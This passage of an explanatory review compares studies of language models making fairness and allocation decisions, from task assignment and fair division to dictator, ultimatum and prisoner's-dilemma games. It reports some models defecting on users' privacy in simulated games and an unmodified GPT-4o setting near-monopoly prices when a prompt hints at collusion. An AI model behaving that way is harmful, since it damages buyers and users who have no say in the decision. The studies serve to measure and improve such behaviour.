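| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi-K2 (3rd) | 0.64 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (4th) | 0.45 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (5th) | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (19th) | 0.44 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5-High (20th) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: pick at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of those with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

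Shi and colleagues emphasise that skill at conversation did not predict the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place on a popular chat leaderboard but came 19th in their ranking. A simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest beat all 20 models, and only five models did better than random choice. The models could see only the three latest rounds, which probably put them at a disadvantage against rules that used the whole record.

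The researchers conclude that most of the models lean towards utilitarianism. This seems overstated, because an allocator that maximized only output would have behaved more like the returns-based rule, which was nearly 1.8 times as efficient as the best model. GPT-5-High produced the most unequal allocations and had the second-lowest efficiency of the models. Part of the reason may be that each recipient had a general-ability rating. Models that ranked high for conversation tended to keep following these ratings even when the results favored other recipients.

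Choosing the benchmark's measures is also a moral choice. Kimi-K2 would rank first on fairness alone, and Hunyuan-TurboS on efficiency alone. Measuring fairness by counting tasks treats work as a benefit, even when the recipient fails at it. Someone who thinks good workers deserve more work would not call equal numbers of tasks fair. The models also saw their efficiency and fairness figures after every round, which gave them a hint of what the researchers cared about.

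Small changes to the prompt altered the allocations. When Shi and colleagues limited the models' reasoning to one sentence, DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45, while its efficiency rose. The instruction didn't mention fairness, so a company that asks for short answers to save money could unknowingly change who gets the work.

The researchers also tried four kinds of persuasion on the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked models. Threatening penalties for inequality and promising rewards for equality each raised fairness by 0.08 on average, but lowered efficiency by 6.3 and 7.3 points respectively. Appeals to evidence raised fairness by only 0.03, and appeals to its intrinsic value by 0.02. The effect of threats on fairness ranged from a gain of 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4 to a loss of 0.02 for DeepSeek-V3.1. A prompt that penalises inequality sets an objective, so a model that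 responds to it is partly following instructions. The effect of shorter answers is more worrying because nobody asked the models for that effect.

### Producing a fair division and recognising one

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest way to divide a few items that could not be split. They tested the models 100 times on each problem and compared the answers with people's answers from a 2007 study.

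One of their examples shows how the notions of fairness conflict. The first recipient values items X, Y and Z at 45, 20 and 35, while the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. The allocator may leave an item out:

| First gets | Second gets | Left out | Benefits | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Z | Y | – | 80 and 40 | Largest total |
| X | Y and Z | – | 45 and 65 | Maximin |
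| X | Y | Z | 45 and 40 | No envy |
| Z | X | Y | 35 and 35 | Equal benefits |

A division is free of envy if nobody prefers another recipient's items to their own. In the second row, the first recipient would rather have Y and Z, which are worth 55 to them, than X. Giving Z to neither recipient removes the envy but wastes an item that both value.

People often chose the division with the most equal benefits, but the models rarely did so unless it was also envy-free. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave envy-free answers 51% of the time, compared with 44% for people, largely because it tended to give each recipient their favourite item and leave the other items unallocated if necessary. In problems with more items, every model except GPT-4o often proposed divisions that met none of the standards. When there was also money to share, people used it to even out the benefits, and GPT-4o was the only model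 that did the same.

The results changed when the models could choose from a menu of divisions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then consistently picked the equal one as the fairest. This suggests that part of their difficulty was in finding an equal division rather than in valuing it. Operators could therefore have an ordinary program generate the options. But whoever designs the menu then has considerable influence, and someone still has to decide whether equal benefits are the right goal. In the example above, both recipients do better with the envy-free division than with the equal one.

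Without an explicit request for fairness, the models mostly maximised total benefit. When Hosseini and Khanna made the decision maker one of the recipients, every model's answers changed, but people's answers showed no statistically significant change.

### Sharing with another player

Cook and colleagues tested ten models whose weights anyone can download, including versions of Mistral, Phi 4, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 4. In their dictator game, player A offers player B a share of a pot. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so A has no selfish reason to offer anything.

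Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot. Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. Several models' offers also depended on the role that the prompt gave them. These figures come from the researchers' fitted estimates for prompts that did not ask for reasons:

| Model | Advising player A | Addressed directly as a player | Told to act as player A |
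|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

Llama 4 Scout gives a selfish recommendation when asked for advice but splits equally when asked to play. Asking for advice is closer to how people use an assistant, so tests that have a model play may overstate how fair its advice would be.

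To compare models with people, Cook and colleagues estimated how strongly each model dislikes having more than the other player. For offers up to half, their formula for the value of an offer is

(1 − p) − α(1 − 2p).

Raising the offer by 0.1 lowers the player's payoff by 0.1 but removes 0.2α of discomfort. The best offer is therefore half if α is above 0.5, and nothing if it is below. The estimates of α, converted from the published logarithms, are about 1.5 for Phi 4, 3.7 for OLMo 2 and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers cite a human average of about 0.42.

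These numbers may not measure any concern for equality. Phi 4's stated reason for offering 40% was that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3's reason for a tiny offer was that the other player would probably accept something rather than nothing. Both reasons belong to the ultimatum game, where a refusal costs the proposer money. A refusal doesn't cost the proposer money in the dictator game, so both the fair model and the selfish one seem to have drawn on research about a different game.

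The researchers tried to avoid this by disguising the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount of p and keeps the full value if the buyer refuses. The payoffs are the same, but offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero, and other models also became more selfish. Cook and colleagues think the disguise works partly because it stops models from recalling the literature. But the situations also differ morally, since few people think a trader owes an institutional buyer a discount. A model that shares a pot but offers no discount may be responding sensibly to the context.

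Giving the models a persona, such as a 54-year-old secretary from Georgia, had little effect except on Gemma 3. The researchers also changed the models' internal calculations directly. They compared a model's internal activity when the prompt called it "rationally optimizing" with its activity when the prompt called it "fair and equitable". Adding or subtracting the difference while the model worked moved its offers towards zero or towards half. An extremely strong adjustment made even Gemma 3's offers more equal, but the method requires access to the model's weights, which customers of closed models don't have.

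### When moral conduct costs money

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o games that 112 people had played in an earlier study. In the ultimatum game, it proposed an equal split 96% of the time, compared with 51% for people. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, it opened by cooperating 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and its choices barely changed with the payoffs. OpenAI's smaller reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same games, although they accepted offers in the ultimatum game.

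GPT-4o looks much less cooperative in MoralSim, a set of repeated games from *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025). In one game, two rival companies train language models each month. If both respect users' privacy, they split 100 new users equally. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, watchdogs notice and each gets only 30. The other scenarios concern honest reporting under a contract and environmentally safe production. Each scenario also has a version in which players contribute to a shared fund.

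Backmann and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal. Opponents always cooperated or always defected, and in some runs a low payoff ended the game. The table gives the average rate of cooperation in neutral versions of the games and in the moral scenarios:

| Model | Neutral | Moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% |
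| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | 18% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% |

Moral stakes increased cooperation in every model, but none cooperated consistently. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first mover in the other study, but only 20% of the time in the neutral games here. Opponents that always defect explain some of the drop, but a model that cooperated only with cooperators would still have reached about 50%. A DeepSeek-V3 model also ranked first at handing out work but near the bottom here, so neither test measures a general tendency to be fair.

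Every model cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game. Most models cooperated most often under the contract, where cheating harms a partner, and least often in the privacy scenario, where it harms users who have no part in the game. This is a bad sign for allocation, since the people who receive resources usually have no part in the decision either. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models were responding to whether the other player was a partner or a competitor. Rewording the prompts changed cooperation by only about 2 percentage points in the two models they checked, so phrasing probably doesn't explain the differences.

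The scoring also involves a moral judgement, because it counts any defection as immoral, including retaliation against an opponent who always cheats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adapted to its opponents more than the other models did, so someone who thinks a broken contract releases the other party would rate it higher than this scoring does.

### Training a preference into a model

Lu and colleagues tried to replace GPT-4o's default behaviour with preferences they chose. They wrote two utility functions, one purely self-interested and one that also counts what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea from Kant. They calculated the best moves in simple games under each function, then trained a copy of GPT-4o on the resulting reasoning and choices. They trained the model rather than prompting it because a prompt that works in one game may fail in another.

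The trained preferences carried over to situations outside the games. When asked about self-driving cars, both copies favoured saving more lives. The self-interested copy became less willing to buy such a car if its own family would be at risk, while the Kantian copy's answer stayed the same. The models also set prices for two competing sellers:

| Version of GPT-4o | Prompt that hints at collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
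|---|---|---|
| Original | Highest prices, close to a monopoly's | Somewhat above the competitive price |
| Self-interested | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
| Kantian | Above the competitive price, but lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

The original model cooperated with almost everyone in the games but charged buyers the most, so its cooperation again harmed outsiders. An operator can at least check an explicit preference.

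The Kantian preference may still surprise a designer who wants fair offers. In the ultimatum game, an agent with this preference would propose an unequal split and accept any offer. Players are equally likely to have either role, so they earn the same on average whether everyone splits equally or everyone makes and accepts unequal offers. Unequal offers therefore do as well as equal ones on the Kantian test, and better on the self-interested part of the function.

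### Agents that argue for a moral theory

An operator might instead assign a moral theory to each of several agents and let them debate. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin tried this with Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026). In each of 600 debates, two agents discussed for three rounds how to divide a hospital's intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight patients. One agent could consult documents on an assigned theory, while the other had either no theory or instructions to discriminate by characteristics such as race and age.

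These are the average scores of the first agent's final proposals when the other agent had no theory. Lower is better for the Gini index and higher for the other two:

| Assigned theory | Expected survival | Gini index | Share of needs met for the worst-off patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.17 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Egalitarian | 5.11 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Rawlsian | 4.94 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Prioritarian | 5.54 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
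| Care ethics | 5.40 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

The prioritarian agent, whose theory gives extra weight to disadvantaged patients, achieved higher expected survival than the utilitarian agent and did better for the worst-off than the Rawlsian agent. The egalitarian agent did not achieve the lowest inequality. Chaki and colleagues suspect that the models have a built-in leaning towards prioritarianism. Another possible explanation is that the agents were bad at working out which allocation their theory recommends.

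The measures are unreliable here because they count a need as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource, so a minute of nursing counts as much as a full week. Agents that spread resources thinly could score well on all three measures without helping patients much.

Chaki and colleagues argue that debate can produce a fair joint allocation that neither agent would have reached alone. But they score each agent's final proposal separately, and a hospital can carry out only one. When the partner was biased, the Rawlsian agent's proposals met 59% of the worst-off patient's needs, while the biased agent's met 6%. Under all five theories, the first agent's proposals served the worst-off patient less well when its partner was biased than when its partner was neutral. An operator would need a rule for choosing between the final proposals, and that rule might affect the allocation more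 than the debate does.

Assigning a model a moral theory may not even make its answers consistent with each other. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small models, Mistral 7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B, to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists. They asked three versions of each moral question, including questions about fairness and efficiency, and translated the answers into formal logic. The share of answer pairs that contradicted each other ranged from almost none to 78%. Some of the contradictions may have come from another language model that helped with the translation, and larger models may be more consistent.

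### From simulated games to real allocations

A sceptic can object that this tells us little about deployed systems. Nothing is at stake in a game, and models may recognise it from their training, whereas a real operator writes detailed instructions and staff may review the results. Backmann and colleagues accept that their games leave out much of the complexity of real decisions. For example, the games always reveal what each player did.

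The objection is right about the numbers. GPT-4o's cooperation rate differed by more than 70 percentage points between two sets of games, so neither figure predicts what it would do with housing applications. The results also don't automatically transfer to newer models. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them. Minor updates made little difference to the scores for handing out work, which fell from 30.1 for DeepSeek-V3 to 29.0 for V3.1. But cooperation fell from nearly universal with GPT-4o to almost none with reasoning models.

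The objection is weaker against the finding that models allocate differently depending on their role, the length of their answers or whether they can choose from a menu, because real prompts also set these conditions, often for reasons unrelated to fairness. Detailed instructions solve the problem only if they cover equity, and an operator who never considered equity will leave the model's defaults in place.

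An operator can test for this by running the intended model and prompt on past cases, then changing the role, the answer length and the order of the applicants. If the allocations change, the prompt has left something important undecided. The operator should also compare the results with those of a simple rule. If the rule does as well, an ordinary program can apply it, and the operator can use the language model only to extract facts from the applications.
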